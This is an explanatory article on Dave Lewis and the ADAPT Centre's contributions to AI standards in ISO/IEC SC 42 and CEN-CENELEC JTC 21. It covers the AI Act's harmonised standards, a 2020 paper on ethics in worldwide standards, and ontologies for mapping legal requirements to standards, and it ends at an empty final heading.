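# Dave Lewis and the ADAPT Centre's work on AI standards in ISO/IEC SC 42 and CEN-CENELEC JTC 21

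## Dave Lewis, ADAPT and the committees that write AI standards

Dave Lewis is a professor of computer science at Trinity College Dublin and a senior figure in the ADAPT Centre, a publicly funded Irish research centre for AI and digital content. Since 2018 he has helped write international standards for artificial intelligence. A standard is a published document in which experts from many countries agree on terms, methods or requirements for building and running a technology. Lewis works on two standards committees through Ireland's standards body, the National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI). ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) writes AI standards for the whole world. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 (JTC 21) writes European ones, including those that the European Commission has requested to support the AI Act, the 2024 EU law that regulates AI systems according to their risks. With colleagues, Lewis has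 also published papers on how far such standards can advance ethical aims and how well they fit the law.

### From translation software to AI

Trinity College Dublin's *Academic Staff* page lists Lewis as a professor and John Kelleher as ADAPT's director. Older biographies, several still online, describe Lewis as an associate professor and the centre's deputy or acting director. He was interim director in February 2024 and an associate director by October that year.

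Lewis worked on telecommunications and translation before he turned to AI standards. His first publications, from 1993, are about broadband networks and the services that run on them. In the research statement on his Trinity College Dublin profile, he describes his subject as "management knowledge", meaning what organisations need to tell each other when they share a goal but none can decide for the rest. Shared data formats are one answer to that problem, and he spent much of the following two decades on them.

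The best-documented result is the Internationalization Tag Set 2.0, a set of labels for web pages and similar files. An author can use it to mark, for instance, a product name that translation software should leave unchanged. Lewis co-chaired the group responsible for it at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. W3C (2013) issued the tag set as a Recommendation, its name for a finished standard, on 29 October 2013. The listed editors include Lewis and David Filip, then at the University of Limerick, who later became the leading Irish figure in SC 42. In the abstract of *Internationalization Tag Set (ITS) Version 2.0* (2013), Filip, McCance and colleagues present the tags as a way to build automated language processing into the web's core technologies. The tags also work with XLIFF, a format from another standards consortium, OASIS, for passing texts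 between translation tools. ADAPT Centre's *Dave Lewis* biography credits him with leading work on language-technology standards at both W3C and OASIS.

From about 2016 his publications turn towards personal data and research ethics. In 2018 he, Harshvardhan Pandit and two colleagues released a machine-readable edition of the EU's data protection law, an early use of the method he and Pandit later applied to the AI Act. That year he also headed Ireland's delegation to SC 42's working group on trustworthy AI, according to his Trinity profile. He has also spent three months as a researcher in residence at the Irish parliament, studying ways for the public to take part in regulating AI, according to the Oireachtas page *Researcher in residence Prof. David Lewis*.

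### How an expert's idea becomes a standard

The members of ISO and IEC, the two organisations behind SC 42, are national standards bodies, as are those of their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. NSAI is the Irish member of all four, so a researcher at Trinity has no vote of his own. NSAI's *AI Standards & Assurance Roadmap* (2023) describes the mirror committees that NSAI convenes, each a group of Irish experts who follow an international committee, comment on its drafts and vote to decide the Irish position. The mirror committee for AI dates from 2018 and covers both SC 42 and JTC 21. It had 46 members in 2024, more than any other subcommittee in NSAI's *Annual Report 2024* on information technology.

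Working groups of experts nominated by the national bodies draft the standards. At SC 42 an idea usually starts as a preliminary work item, which involves no commitment. If the group thinks the idea is ready, the national bodies vote on a formal proposal, and enough of them must also promise experts to do the work. The group then writes working drafts, followed by a committee draft on which every national body can comment. The next stage is a draft international standard, which passes if two thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. There may be one more vote, on a final draft, before publication.

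A status list from about autumn 2024, on the Bureau of Indian Standards website, shows projects at different stages in working group 3 (WG 3), SC 42's group on trustworthiness. A document on AI systems that nudge people's behaviour had reached the working-draft stage, one on reliability was about to go to its first ballot, and one on "trustworthiness fact labels" had barely begun. An item on human oversight had already produced one approved project, and the group was keeping it open to develop a second.

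Experts do influence these standards, but their influence is hard to trace. They can propose text, argue for it in meetings, send comments through their national body, or draft the document as project editor. All of the text must still withstand objections from other countries, and ISO and IEC do not print contributors' names. An Irish vote does not always reflect a debate among Irish experts either, because NSAI has a default voting policy to ensure that it answers every ballot.

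SC 42 publishes technical reports as well as international standards. A technical report collects information, such as a survey of known risks or existing methods. It contains no requirements, so nobody can comply with it or be certified against it, and a simple majority of the committee's participating members can approve it. An international standard may set requirements, which it marks with the word "shall". ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and an auditor can certify the organisation against them.

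CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, the younger of the two committees, in June 2021. Its predecessor, a focus group of more than 80 experts formed in December 2018, had published a road map for European AI standards in September 2020. Countries may ignore the ISO/IEC standards that SC 42 writes, but national bodies in 34 countries must adopt JTC 21's European standards word for word.

The two committees share a good deal of text. Under the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement between IEC and CENELEC, JTC 21 can refer to an SC 42 document or adopt it whole as a European standard. The European Commission prefers international standards where they match the Act, but some do not. In July 2023 NSAI expected ISO/IEC 42001, then in its final draft, to become the basis for checks under the Act. The Commission disagreed because the standard's goals and definitions differ from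 those of the quality management system the Act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a separate European standard, now EN 18286.

### What a harmonised standard does under the AI Act

The Act's main technical requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those with certain listed uses, such as recruitment, or in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. These requirements are broad: training data, for example, must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", but the Act does not specify what a provider (the organisation that develops a system and markets it under its own name) should measure to show this. Harmonised standards are meant to supply such details.

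The process starts with a request. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a draft in May 2022 and adopted the final version in May 2023. It covers ten subjects:

- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping
- transparency towards users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

JTC 21 then drafts the standards. Commission officials attend as "European Counsellors" to notice early when a draft departs from the law, but they do not write text.

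A standard published by CEN and CENELEC gains legal force under the Act only after the Commission has checked that it accurately reflects the legal requirements and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. An annex shows which clauses of the standard cover which requirements of the Act. A system that meets the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers (the presumption of conformity). According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts the system must show that it falls short.

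Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the company may ignore them and argue from first principles that its data are representative enough. If it follows a cited standard on datasets, it can point to that standard instead. The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so a standard on datasets doesn't help the company show that it has met its duties on human oversight.

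Before sale, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider does this assessment itself. The provider of a biometric system may choose to do so only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the substitute specifications that the Commission can issue. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out assessments. AI in regulated products generally follows the procedure that already governs the product. NSAI is already a notified body for medical devices, and in 2023 it was preparing to seek the same status for AI.

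By October 2026 CEN and CENELEC had published one of the requested standards, the one on quality management, according to the briefing European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's researchers updated that month. Late standards had by then helped to move the law itself. The EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and its second recital gives the delay in preparing standards as one of the reasons. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank, puts its entry into force at 27 July 2026. That was six days before the rules for the listed high-risk uses would have begun to apply. The dates are now these:

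| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models, notified bodies, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions added in 2026, such as AI made to produce sexual images of people without their consent; a transparency duty for certain content-generating systems on the market before August 2026 |
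| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for every member state to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI, in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the listed uses (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

### The Irish part

Ireland's most visible position is in SC 42's WG 3. NSAI supplies the group's secretariat, and David Filip has been its convenor, the person who runs it. Filip also headed Ireland's delegation to SC 42 and chaired the mirror committee in Dublin. In a news item from about 2020, the ADAPT Centre calls him the convener of SC 42 itself. This appears to be a mistake, since subcommittees are led by chairs. *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* (Lewis, Hogan and colleagues, 2020), which Filip co-wrote, lists him in its author biographies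 as convenor of WG 3.

Filip worked at ADAPT when that paper appeared, but by 2021 he had moved to the technology company Huawei. The Indian status list still lists him as convenor about three years later, with Aditya Mohan of NSAI as secretary, so the credit for the post goes more to Ireland than to ADAPT. The same caution applies to two other posts that NSAI reported for 2024, the convenorship of SC 42's working group on foundational standards and the project editorship of ISO/IEC 42001, because NSAI attributes both to its experts without naming them.

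Lewis led the 2018 delegation, and his other documented work in SC 42 was as an expert contributor. In the same item, ADAPT credits him with work on definitions, including those of "artificial intelligence", "knowledge" and several language-processing terms. It also says that he and Filip completed work on ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 technical report on trustworthiness in AI. ADAPT, his employer, calls his role in the terminology "central". That may well be right, given his two decades of work on shared vocabularies, but it is hard to check because neither ISO/IEC standards nor technical reports list their authors. His editorship at W3C is much easier to verify.

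Lewis and ADAPT's work in JTC 21 is less well documented. The committee held its ninth plenary meeting in Dublin from 12 to 14 February 2024, its first since EU negotiators had reached a provisional deal on the AI Act. NSAI (2024) named Microsoft Ireland as co-host and the company's Leopardstown offices as the venue. Over 80 experts attended. ADAPT's part was a side event on the first evening, a panel held with NSAI at Trinity Business School and titled "Shaping the future through AI Standards". The junior minister Dara Calleary gave the opening address, and ADAPT researchers demonstrated some of their work. In ADAPT Centre's *Artificial Intelligence experts gather in Dublin* (2024), Lewis, then interim director, said that the meeting would advance European consensus on standards critical to the Act's success. He called ADAPT "an active contributor to AI standards development" at international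 and European level, through NSAI and its participation in the joint committees.

Lewis's Trinity profile and a biography from a doctoral training centre, CRT in AI's *Dr. Dave Lewis*, both describe him as active in JTC 21, but no available source gives him a named role in the committee. NSAI's list of the leadership posts its experts held in 2024 has a dozen entries across information technology, none of them in JTC 21. Another ADAPT researcher, Delaram Golpayegani, whose doctoral research supplied much of the group's later work on the AI Act, belongs to NSAI and takes part in AI standardisation at both levels, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Dr. Delaram Golpayegani* page. Public records do not show which clauses of which European drafts either of them influenced.

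In October 2024, NSAI gave Lewis an Excellence in Standards award for his contributions to international standards in data governance and AI. NSAI runs the Irish committee and sees what its members do, so its judgement carries some weight. The ADAPT Centre's announcement, *Professor Dave Lewis Honoured with NSAI Excellence in Standards Award* (2024), praises his influence on industry and policymakers but does not name any standards.

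## Whether a worldwide AI standard can include ethics

National bodies from many countries vote on every SC 42 document, so a worldwide standard can contain only what societies with different moral traditions will accept. In a 2020 paper, Lewis, Filip, Linda Hogan (an ethicist who works across cultures and religions) and P. J. Wall (who studies mobile health technology in Sierra Leone) considered how much room this leaves for ethics. They conclude that an international standard cannot settle which values should govern AI, but they think it can give people shared terms for their disagreements and a procedure for involving those whom a system affects.

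### Why a standard cannot settle the values

In 2019, agreement on a common set of values for AI seemed possible. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, had agreed principles for AI, and that summer the G20 countries, including China and Russia, adopted principles drawn from them. An expert group of the European Commission and the engineers' association IEEE had published similar principles.

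Lewis and colleagues thought this agreement was fragile. The G20 only "noted" the part of its statement on international cooperation. Principles are also hard to apply when they conflict, such as when a system harms a few people but benefits many others.

Countries also disagree about human rights, which makes it harder to use them to settle such conflicts. The paper sets aside the view that human rights are a Western idea of limited use elsewhere, and takes up a milder objection that Singapore's delegation made at a UN conference in 1993. On this view, human rights are universal, but the list in the UN's 1948 declaration reflects Western priorities and needs to be reconsidered. Asian governments asked that year for an interpretation of rights that allows for regional history, culture and religion. That can mean giving more weight to the community, to the duties that go with a person's role,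 and to economic and social rights ahead of civil and political ones. Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition, likewise puts relationships before the individual.

The authors give China's social credit system as an example. Critics see it as a threat to individual freedom, the government says it benefits society, and media reports described public support. The authors say it is unclear whether that support reflects a communitarian outlook or a reluctance to criticise the government. Some of their other evidence is open to the same doubt, because governments that argue for "Asian values" may have their own reasons for wanting weaker rights. But official disagreement is enough to support the practical conclusion, because national bodies decide what goes into an ISO standard.

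### Counting requirements and recommendations

The authors next compared how firmly the OECD, the EU expert group and IEEE had worded their principles. They borrowed three categories from ISO's drafting rules. A requirement is an objectively verifiable criterion that an organisation must meet to claim conformance. A recommendation suggests a course of action without excluding others, and a permission gives consent to do something. Lewis and colleagues counted these normative statements:

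| Document (2019) | Total | Requirements | Recommendations | Permissions | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on AI | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| EU expert group's guidelines | 68 | 21 | 39 | 7 | 1 |
| IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* | 43 | 13 | 29 | 0 | 1 |

The OECD wrote for governments that would make their own policies, so it only makes recommendations. The authors read the expert group's 21 requirements as a hint that the EU might later certify or enforce some of them, and the EU has since legislated. Six of the expert group's 12 statements on accountability are requirements, but only one of its nine on transparency is.

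The coding involved a good deal of judgement. The researchers relied mainly on keywords, counting "must" as a requirement, "should" as a recommendation, and "can" or "may" as a permission. But none of the three documents claims to follow ISO's drafting rules, so the researchers also had to interpret other phrases. They treated "critical" as a sign of a requirement in the expert group's text and "important" as a sign of a recommendation in IEEE's. They split sentences that made several checkable statements, so the totals depend partly on where they divided them. The paper does not mention a second coder or a measure of agreement. Under ISO's definition, a requirement must also be verifiable, and a statement can contain "must" without being verifiable. The contrast between the OECD and the other two would probably remain after a recount, but small differences in the table mean little.

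### Six roles and the links between them

If a standard cannot fix the values, it can still fix how the parties communicate about them. For this the authors propose six roles, several of which one organisation may hold at once:

- A data provider supplies the data for creating an AI system. The role includes the people whom the data describe.
- An AI system creator designs, develops and trains the system.
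- An AI system operator builds the system into a product or service and deploys it.
- An AI user consumes that product or service.
- An oversight authority is a body that all the others recognise as having authority over the process.
- An associate stakeholder is anyone else whom the system affects, or who believes that it affects them.

The paper lists 18 links between these roles where a standard might help. Some connect two parties in the same role, such as users who pool their assessments of a product for a class action.

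A software firm (the creator) might train a model to rank job applicants, which a recruitment website (the operator) then builds into its service. Before the sale, the firm would give the website a declaration of conformance, including limits within which the system's bias and effectiveness should stay. Afterwards the two would exchange test results and incident reports. A standard could set out what these documents must contain and how to measure bias, so that the website could compare suppliers from different countries. It could leave the website, its customers or the law to decide how large a gap between male and female applicants is acceptable.

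The authors expected SC 42 to manage the links along this supply chain fairly well, by extending existing standards on risk management, IT governance and testing. They expected more difficulty with oversight authorities and associate stakeholders, because governments were slow to regulate AI and societies differ in their priorities.

### Borrowing from social responsibility

SC 42 had already faced this problem in 2019, when its working group on trustworthiness, WG 3, set up a group to document ethical and societal issues on condition that it not adopt any specific set of values. This condition made it hard to use the principles of the OECD, the EU experts or IEEE. The group therefore considered starting from ISO 26000, ISO's 2010 guidance on social responsibility. ISO 26000 is not about AI, but ISO had already accepted it, so the group would not have to negotiate a list of values from scratch.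 The guidance is still not neutral, because the core areas that ISO's members agreed on in 2010 include human rights and labour practices.

A companion guide for standards writers, ISO Guide 82, divides social responsibility into 37 issues in six areas, plus organisational governance. Lewis and colleagues matched the statements from the three documents to these issues. (Their printed table shows only 36, because the numbering skips one under fair operating practices.)

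| Area | OECD | EU expert group | IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 13 | 41 | 32 |
| Consumer issues | 3 | 30 | 21 |
| Organisational governance | 2 | 15 | 6 |
| Community involvement and development | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Labour practices | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Environment | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Fair operating practices | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A statement could count under more than one issue, so these figures are not shares of each document. For example, the expert group's 68 statements produce 105 entries.

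The high count for human rights also overstates how much the documents cover the rights themselves, since they have more about ways to complain. Of the expert group's 41 human rights entries, 19 concern resolving grievances, and 18 of its 30 consumer entries concern support, complaints and disputes. The authors explain that statements about transparency and accountability often fitted both categories. None of the documents has an entry under fundamental rights at work.

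Lewis and colleagues were more worried about the topics the documents barely covered or left out. Labour practices had ten entries across all three documents, despite wide concern that AI would disrupt jobs. Fair competition had none, although a few multinationals dominated the development of AI. Part of the labour gap may exist because the expert group, according to Lewis and colleagues, concentrated on the individual rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and passed over solidarity, which covers collective action at work.

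### What SC 42 published

Lewis's biography in the 2020 paper lists him as a contributor to two SC 42 documents, which became the technical reports ISO/IEC TR 24028 and TR 24368. India has adopted both without changes. The Bureau of Indian Standards published the text of TR 24028 as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The report surveys threats to AI systems, such as bias, opaque models and tampering with training data, and countermeasures such as explanations, human control and testing.

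TR 24028 defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". This definition does not commit anyone to particular values, because stakeholders may expect safety, privacy or something else. Stakeholders include anyone who is affected by a decision or believes they are, and the definition provides no way to choose between them when their expectations conflict. For example, an employer who wants quick shortlists might find software that ranks job applicants trustworthy, while applicants who expect reasons for a rejection might not.

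One passage on stakeholders in TR 24028 matches the 2020 paper almost word for word. According to both, it is not enough to speak of "trustworthy AI" without specifying "who trusts whom in what aspects" of it. The draft report was already out for ballot when the journal received the paper in August 2019. The match does not show who wrote the passage, but it is the clearest sign that the paper's ideas and SC 42's text have a common source.

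TR 24368, published in 2022, deals with ethics directly. Its text, in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Ethical and Societal Concerns* (2023), states that the report is not intended to advocate a specific set of values. Its list of sources begins with ISO Guide 82, the companion to ISO 26000, but most of its structure follows a survey of AI principles by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The 14 themes include labour practices and community involvement, two areas where the 2020 mapping had found gaps. The labour theme covers collective bargaining, retraining and the conditions of outsourced workers who prepare training data. No theme is devoted to fair competition.

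The report is somewhat less neutral than its scope suggests. It describes human rights as "fundamental moral principles" that belong to every person, and notes that some literature finds certain human values potentially universal. But it acknowledges that AI principles can contradict each other, and leaves each organisation to resolve such conflicts. An organisation might, for example, set up a review body whose senior members decide the hardest cases and record their decisions as precedents.

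### Does consultation resolve a disagreement?

Suppose the recruitment website consults the people its software affects. Some applicants object to any ranking by machine, while employers reply that human recruiters were slower and no fairer. The website hears both groups, publishes a report and opens a channel for complaints. This can help, because applicants may turn out to be objecting to something the software doesn't do, or both sides may accept human review of every rejection. If they still disagree, though, the website can document the dispute, do what suits its customers and still have followed the procedure.

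Lewis and colleagues largely concede the point, writing that international standards require consensus and "cannot directly resolve such global variances". They hope to manage the differences instead. ISO 26000 treats community involvement as part of a company's responsibility, which could help multinationals respond to local views wherever they operate. Standardised reports on community consultations would then give local authorities a basis for oversight. Lewis and colleagues also see a role for data trusts and data cooperatives, new civil-society bodies that could use shared formats to exchange information and offset the power of large AI companies.

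This reply depends on an authority that can act on the reports. Under the paper's definition, all the other parties must recognise that authority, which presupposes some of the agreement that is missing. The paper also identifies few concrete plans for such bodies at the time. Where a government itself runs the disputed system, reporting it to the authorities may achieve little. Consultation also rests on a value judgement, that affected people deserve a hearing. This is probably easier to agree on than a full list of rights, but some governments would reject it too.

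Others want standards to commit to more. In *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit*, the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and human rights groups, objects that some AI standards defer to each country's "applicable legal requirements" instead of international human rights norms. Other standards replace rights with words such as "ethics" or "trust". Companies can then apply the same standard everywhere while people in different countries receive different protection. This fairly describes the drawback of the 2020 approach, but a stronger text would still need enough national bodies to vote for it.

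### Later work on ethics

In December 2025 ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, moved towards the critics' position. According to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025), they promised to include social as well as technical matters in their standards and to deepen their understanding of human rights. They also recognised the "universality" of those rights, which Lewis and colleagues had described as disputed. The Seoul Statement is a general commitment and adds no requirement to any existing standard.

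SC 42's next document on ethics is more practical than TR 24368 but still offers only guidance. ISO's draft 22443, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on addressing societal concerns and ethical considerations*, covers how organisations can identify and deal with societal and ethical concerns throughout an AI system's life. It reached the formal approval stage on 18 May 2026, according to ISS, Serbia's standards institute. IEEE followed up its principles with a standard that gives engineers a process for considering ethical values during design. ISO and IEC also publish this standard, but it has no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness, according to the Standards Council of Canada's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022* (2022).

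JTC 21 can be more definite about values because the EU has already written its own into law. In webinar slides on the committee's work, Alessio Tartaro lists risks to EU values and fundamental rights among the matters its risk management standard needs to cover. The committee has also written a standard on ethics, EN 18274, which it sent out for comment in September 2025 and which appeared in 2026. According to BSI's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026), the standard sets out the knowledge, skills and attitudes required of AI ethicists, including a strong understanding of European values and fundamental rights.

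Unlike TR 24368, EN 18274 contains requirements and names a particular set of values. The requirements apply to AI ethicists rather than AI systems, so an employer could check a job candidate against them. Two ethicists who met all of them could still disagree about whether the recruitment website should rank applicants by machine, and settling such a dispute is outside the standard's stated scope.

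## Comparing the AI Act with standards, requirement by requirement

A provider that follows a harmonised standard still needs to know how much of the law it has met. The annex linking the standard's clauses to the Act is a fairly coarse guide, even though independent consultants check it for the Commission. A clause and an article can cover the same subject but use a word in different senses, or the Act can require something the standard only recommends.

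The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act and ISO/IEC TR 24028, SC 42's report on trustworthiness, define "user" differently, for example. In the draft, a user was a person or organisation that used an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. In the ISO report, it is any individual or group that interacts with a system. For software that ranks job applicants, the draft Act's user was the employer, while ISO's definition could also include an applicant who fills in a form. Instructions written for one of them might be useless to the other. The final Act avoids this clash by calling the employer a "deployer".

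Since 2021, Lewis and several ADAPT colleagues have worked on a more detailed comparison, in which each term and requirement is a separate entry that a computer can search. They broke down a draft of the Act this way and found terms that it left undefined. They have not shown that their matches between the law and the standards are legally correct, and the standard they considered a strong candidate to support the Act turned out not to fit it.

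### Activities, entities and agents

By the end of 2020, SC 42 had published six standards and was working on 23 more, while governments, companies and IEEE were writing their own rules. In *An Ontology for Standardising Trustworthy AI* (2021), Lewis, Filip and Pandit warned that these documents might contradict each other and so undermine trust in AI. They proposed an ontology, a machine-readable set of defined concepts and the relations between them, to help people find gaps and inconsistencies early.

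The ontology has three basic concepts:

- An activity happens over a period of time, such as testing a model.
- An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing, such as a dataset or a policy.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or what another agent does.

An activity uses some entities and generates others. One activity may use what another has generated, so the relations form chains. Other relations show who is responsible for an activity, whether it is part of a larger one, and which other activities direct, evaluate, monitor or control it. A modeller can use these to distinguish the board that sets a company's AI policy from the managers who carry it out.

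Most of this comes from a W3C vocabulary for recording where data came from. Lewis and colleagues also considered a more exact ontology that ISO and IEC were standardising, but it would have needed central control to keep its use consistent. They wanted regulators, companies and standards writers to be able to work separately, so they borrowed only the ontology's distinction between things that persist and things that happen.

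They tried the ontology on SC 42's planned standard for AI management systems, which became ISO/IEC 42001. Work on that standard had only just begun, so they used the template that ISO prescribes for all management system standards. From it they derived 17 activities and 21 entities. Setting AI objectives, for example, generates the objectives and a plan for achieving them. Allocating resources then uses that plan to generate a resource allocation. In the model, three activities belong to top management (setting the AI policy, assigning responsibilities and reviewing the system) and the other 14 to the organisation as a whole.

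The authors then looked for these activities in other SC 42 documents. A draft on AI terms and concepts divided the life of an AI system into eight stages, from inception to retirement. Every stage except retirement was part of the management activity of addressing risks. SC 42's reference architecture for big data describes roles instead of stages, and some of these matched the activities of auditing and capturing requirements. The documents were broadly consistent with the management system but concentrated on different parts of it. SC 42's routine did not ensure that they covered all of it.

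The authors accept that this uneven coverage may suit the individual projects, so someone still has to judge whether a gap matters. The missing link between retirement and risk deserves attention, because a company that retires an AI system may need to deal with the personal data left in it. But a reference architecture for big data has little reason to cover staff training.

### From articles to single requirements

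In 2022, Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis used the ontology to compare the proposed AI Act with the draft ISO/IEC 42001 and an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis (2024), in *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements*, went into more detail with the Trustworthy AI Requirements ontology (TAIR), which treats each requirement as a separate item. They wanted to find out whether a standard addresses every legal requirement, and through which activities or documents. They also wanted to record partial matches, where definitions or strictness differ, and legal terms with no clear counterpart.

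The method has four steps:

1. Extract the terms that the document defines, and record which are broader, narrower or related.
2. Find the clauses that contain "shall" or "shall not", and split them until each entry holds one requirement that cannot be divided further.
3. Link each requirement to the terms it uses and to whoever must carry it out. Record any important term that the document does not define as a "lexical entry", which may need a definition from elsewhere. Then link the requirement to related ones in other documents.
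4. Publish the results in a database that people can search and follow from link to link.

The researchers deliberately kept the links between terms loose. If the database lists one term as narrower than another, a computer cannot infer that everything true of the broader term is true of the narrower one. They chose this approach because trustworthy AI had many competing definitions and few worked cases to test them against.

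TAIR's online demonstration includes a requirement from Article 18 of the draft Act, which obliged providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for ranking job applicants, to draw up technical documentation. The requirement links to the definitions of "provider" and "AI system" in Article 3 of the draft. Article 3 does not define "high-risk AI system" or "technical documentation", so these terms become lexical entries.

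The last link goes to a related requirement in ISO's template for management systems, probably the clause on documented information, which requires an organisation to keep the documents that its management system needs. Both texts use "shall", so they are equally strict. But the draft Act required a file on this product, with contents listed in an annex, whereas the firm might satisfy the template with company-wide policies and audit records. The match is therefore only partial, and the firm would still have to write the file.

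Hernandez and colleagues extracted 118 requirements from the draft Act's rules for providers. They linked these, where relevant, to 46 defined concepts and found 23 terms that still needed a definition, including "risk", "residual risk" and "human oversight". The list of undefined terms is probably the most useful result for people who write standards, because two companies could both follow a rule about "residual risk" and mean different things by it.

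The totals are approximate. The printed tables contain 42 defined concepts and 24 different undefined terms, one of which ("children") appears as both an actor and a process. Three terms, including "placing on the market", are in both tables. The articles listed as sources for the undefined terms do not include Article 14, which covers human oversight.

More seriously, the paper does not report how many of the 118 requirements have a full counterpart in a standard, a partial one or none. A provider would need those figures to judge how much the standard would help it meet the Act's requirements. Searching for "shall" also makes differences in strictness harder to find, because it misses recommendations. If a standard only recommended what the Act requires, the comparison might show no match.

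### How well the authors tested TAIR

TAIR's developers checked it with OOPS!, a program that scans ontologies for 32 common faults, and found only minor ones. For instance, some relations had no declared inverse, so the ontology could record that one item constrains another but did not define the reverse relation. Some items borrowed from other vocabularies had no human-readable label.

This is a reasonable check of the file, but it cannot show whether an article and a clause mean the same thing. To test that, two lawyers could independently match the same articles to clauses, or an auditor could use the links in a real assessment. The authors report no test with lawyers, auditors or companies. They planned to get feedback later from specialists in fields such as healthcare and education, and from scholars in law and ethics.

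They also worked from a draft of the Act and planned to repeat the extraction with the final text. A shorter version of the paper, *Ontology-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements from Regulations and Standards* (2024), has the same three totals and still cites the 2021 proposal. A provider can't safely use those results now because the final Act differs from the draft. For example, Article 18 is now about keeping the technical documentation for ten years, and the Act no longer uses "user" for an organisation that deploys a system.

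Copyright makes the matches harder to check. The ADAPT Centre's web page for the project, *The Trustworthy AI Requirements (TAIR) Ontology*, lists a full version and a restricted version that omits the descriptions of requirements from copyrighted documents. Someone with only the restricted version and no copy of the standard may see that two requirements are linked but cannot compare their wording. This works against one of the project's main aims, to let outsiders inspect the comparison.

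The project received Irish and EU public money and a research gift from Meta, which develops AI and has an interest in how companies can show that they comply with the Act. The authors disclose the gift and do not mention any role for Meta in the research. Readers can check the legal side of TAIR against the public text of the Act, but they would need the standards to check the rest.

### High-risk uses and the meaning of "risk"

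A provider has to know whether the Act's high-risk requirements apply to its system before comparing them with a standard. In a 2023 paper, Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis described the high-risk uses listed in the Act with five concepts: the domain, the system's purpose, its capability, who uses it and whom it affects.

*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Proctify, an invented program that watches students through a webcam during online exams. Its domain is education, its purpose is to detect prohibited behaviour during tests, and its capabilities include facial recognition. The user is an instructor and the person affected is a student. Software can compare this description with patterns for the listed uses and report that the program is probably high-risk.

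Other researchers, especially at Nokia Bell Labs, have used the five concepts. One Nokia study checked them with AI practitioners and compliance experts while evaluating a template for impact reports. The concepts have had more outside scrutiny than TAIR.

The 2026 paper is by Golpayegani, Pandit, Declan O'Sullivan and Lewis, all of ADAPT. It presents new versions of two connected ontologies. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) contains the basic concepts for describing an AI system and its risks. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 more specific ones, including 118 purposes and 44 sources of risk. The researchers revised both through seven versions of the Act, ending with the final text of July 2024. VAIR still contains some purposes that lawmakers removed from the high-risk list, so a provider cannot assume that every purpose in it is high-risk.

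"Risk", one of the terms that TAIR had listed as undefined, shows why such work is needed. The final Act defines it in terms of the probability and severity of harm. ISO's risk vocabulary defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and that effect can be good or bad. The objectives are usually those of the organisation. A firm that sells recruitment software might therefore record the danger of losing customers after a scandal and give less attention to the applicants its software wrongly rejects. The Act's definition covers harm to those applicants whether or not the firm loses money.

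AIRO has its own definition of risk, limited to potential harm. It also separates a consequence, which is the direct outcome of a risk, from its impact on people, society or the environment. One example applies AIRO to a system Uber used to check its drivers' faces. A driver the system failed to recognise twice could lose both their contract and their licence. A company might record this only as a failed identity check, but with AIRO it can also record the harm to the driver. AIRO's definition of risk is a compromise, though, and a court would apply the one in the Act.

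Besides Proctify and Uber, the authors modelled a Spanish police system that assesses whether a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. They acknowledge that three examples are a limited test. Better evidence is that members of a W3C community group discussed the new concepts and agreed to include them in the data protection vocabulary the group maintains. The authors had opened that discussion themselves, so the review was not fully independent.

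Golpayegani and colleagues also analysed 63 works that cite their AIRO paper and 58 that cite their VAIR paper, or 111 different works, since ten cite both. Of those citing the AIRO paper, 22 reuse the ontologies, as do eight of those citing the VAIR paper. IBM's researchers, for example, used AIRO in a tool for managing AI risks. Most of the other works cite the ontologies as background or related research. The reuse is good evidence that the concepts are convenient, but only one of the works evaluated VAIR directly.

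### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

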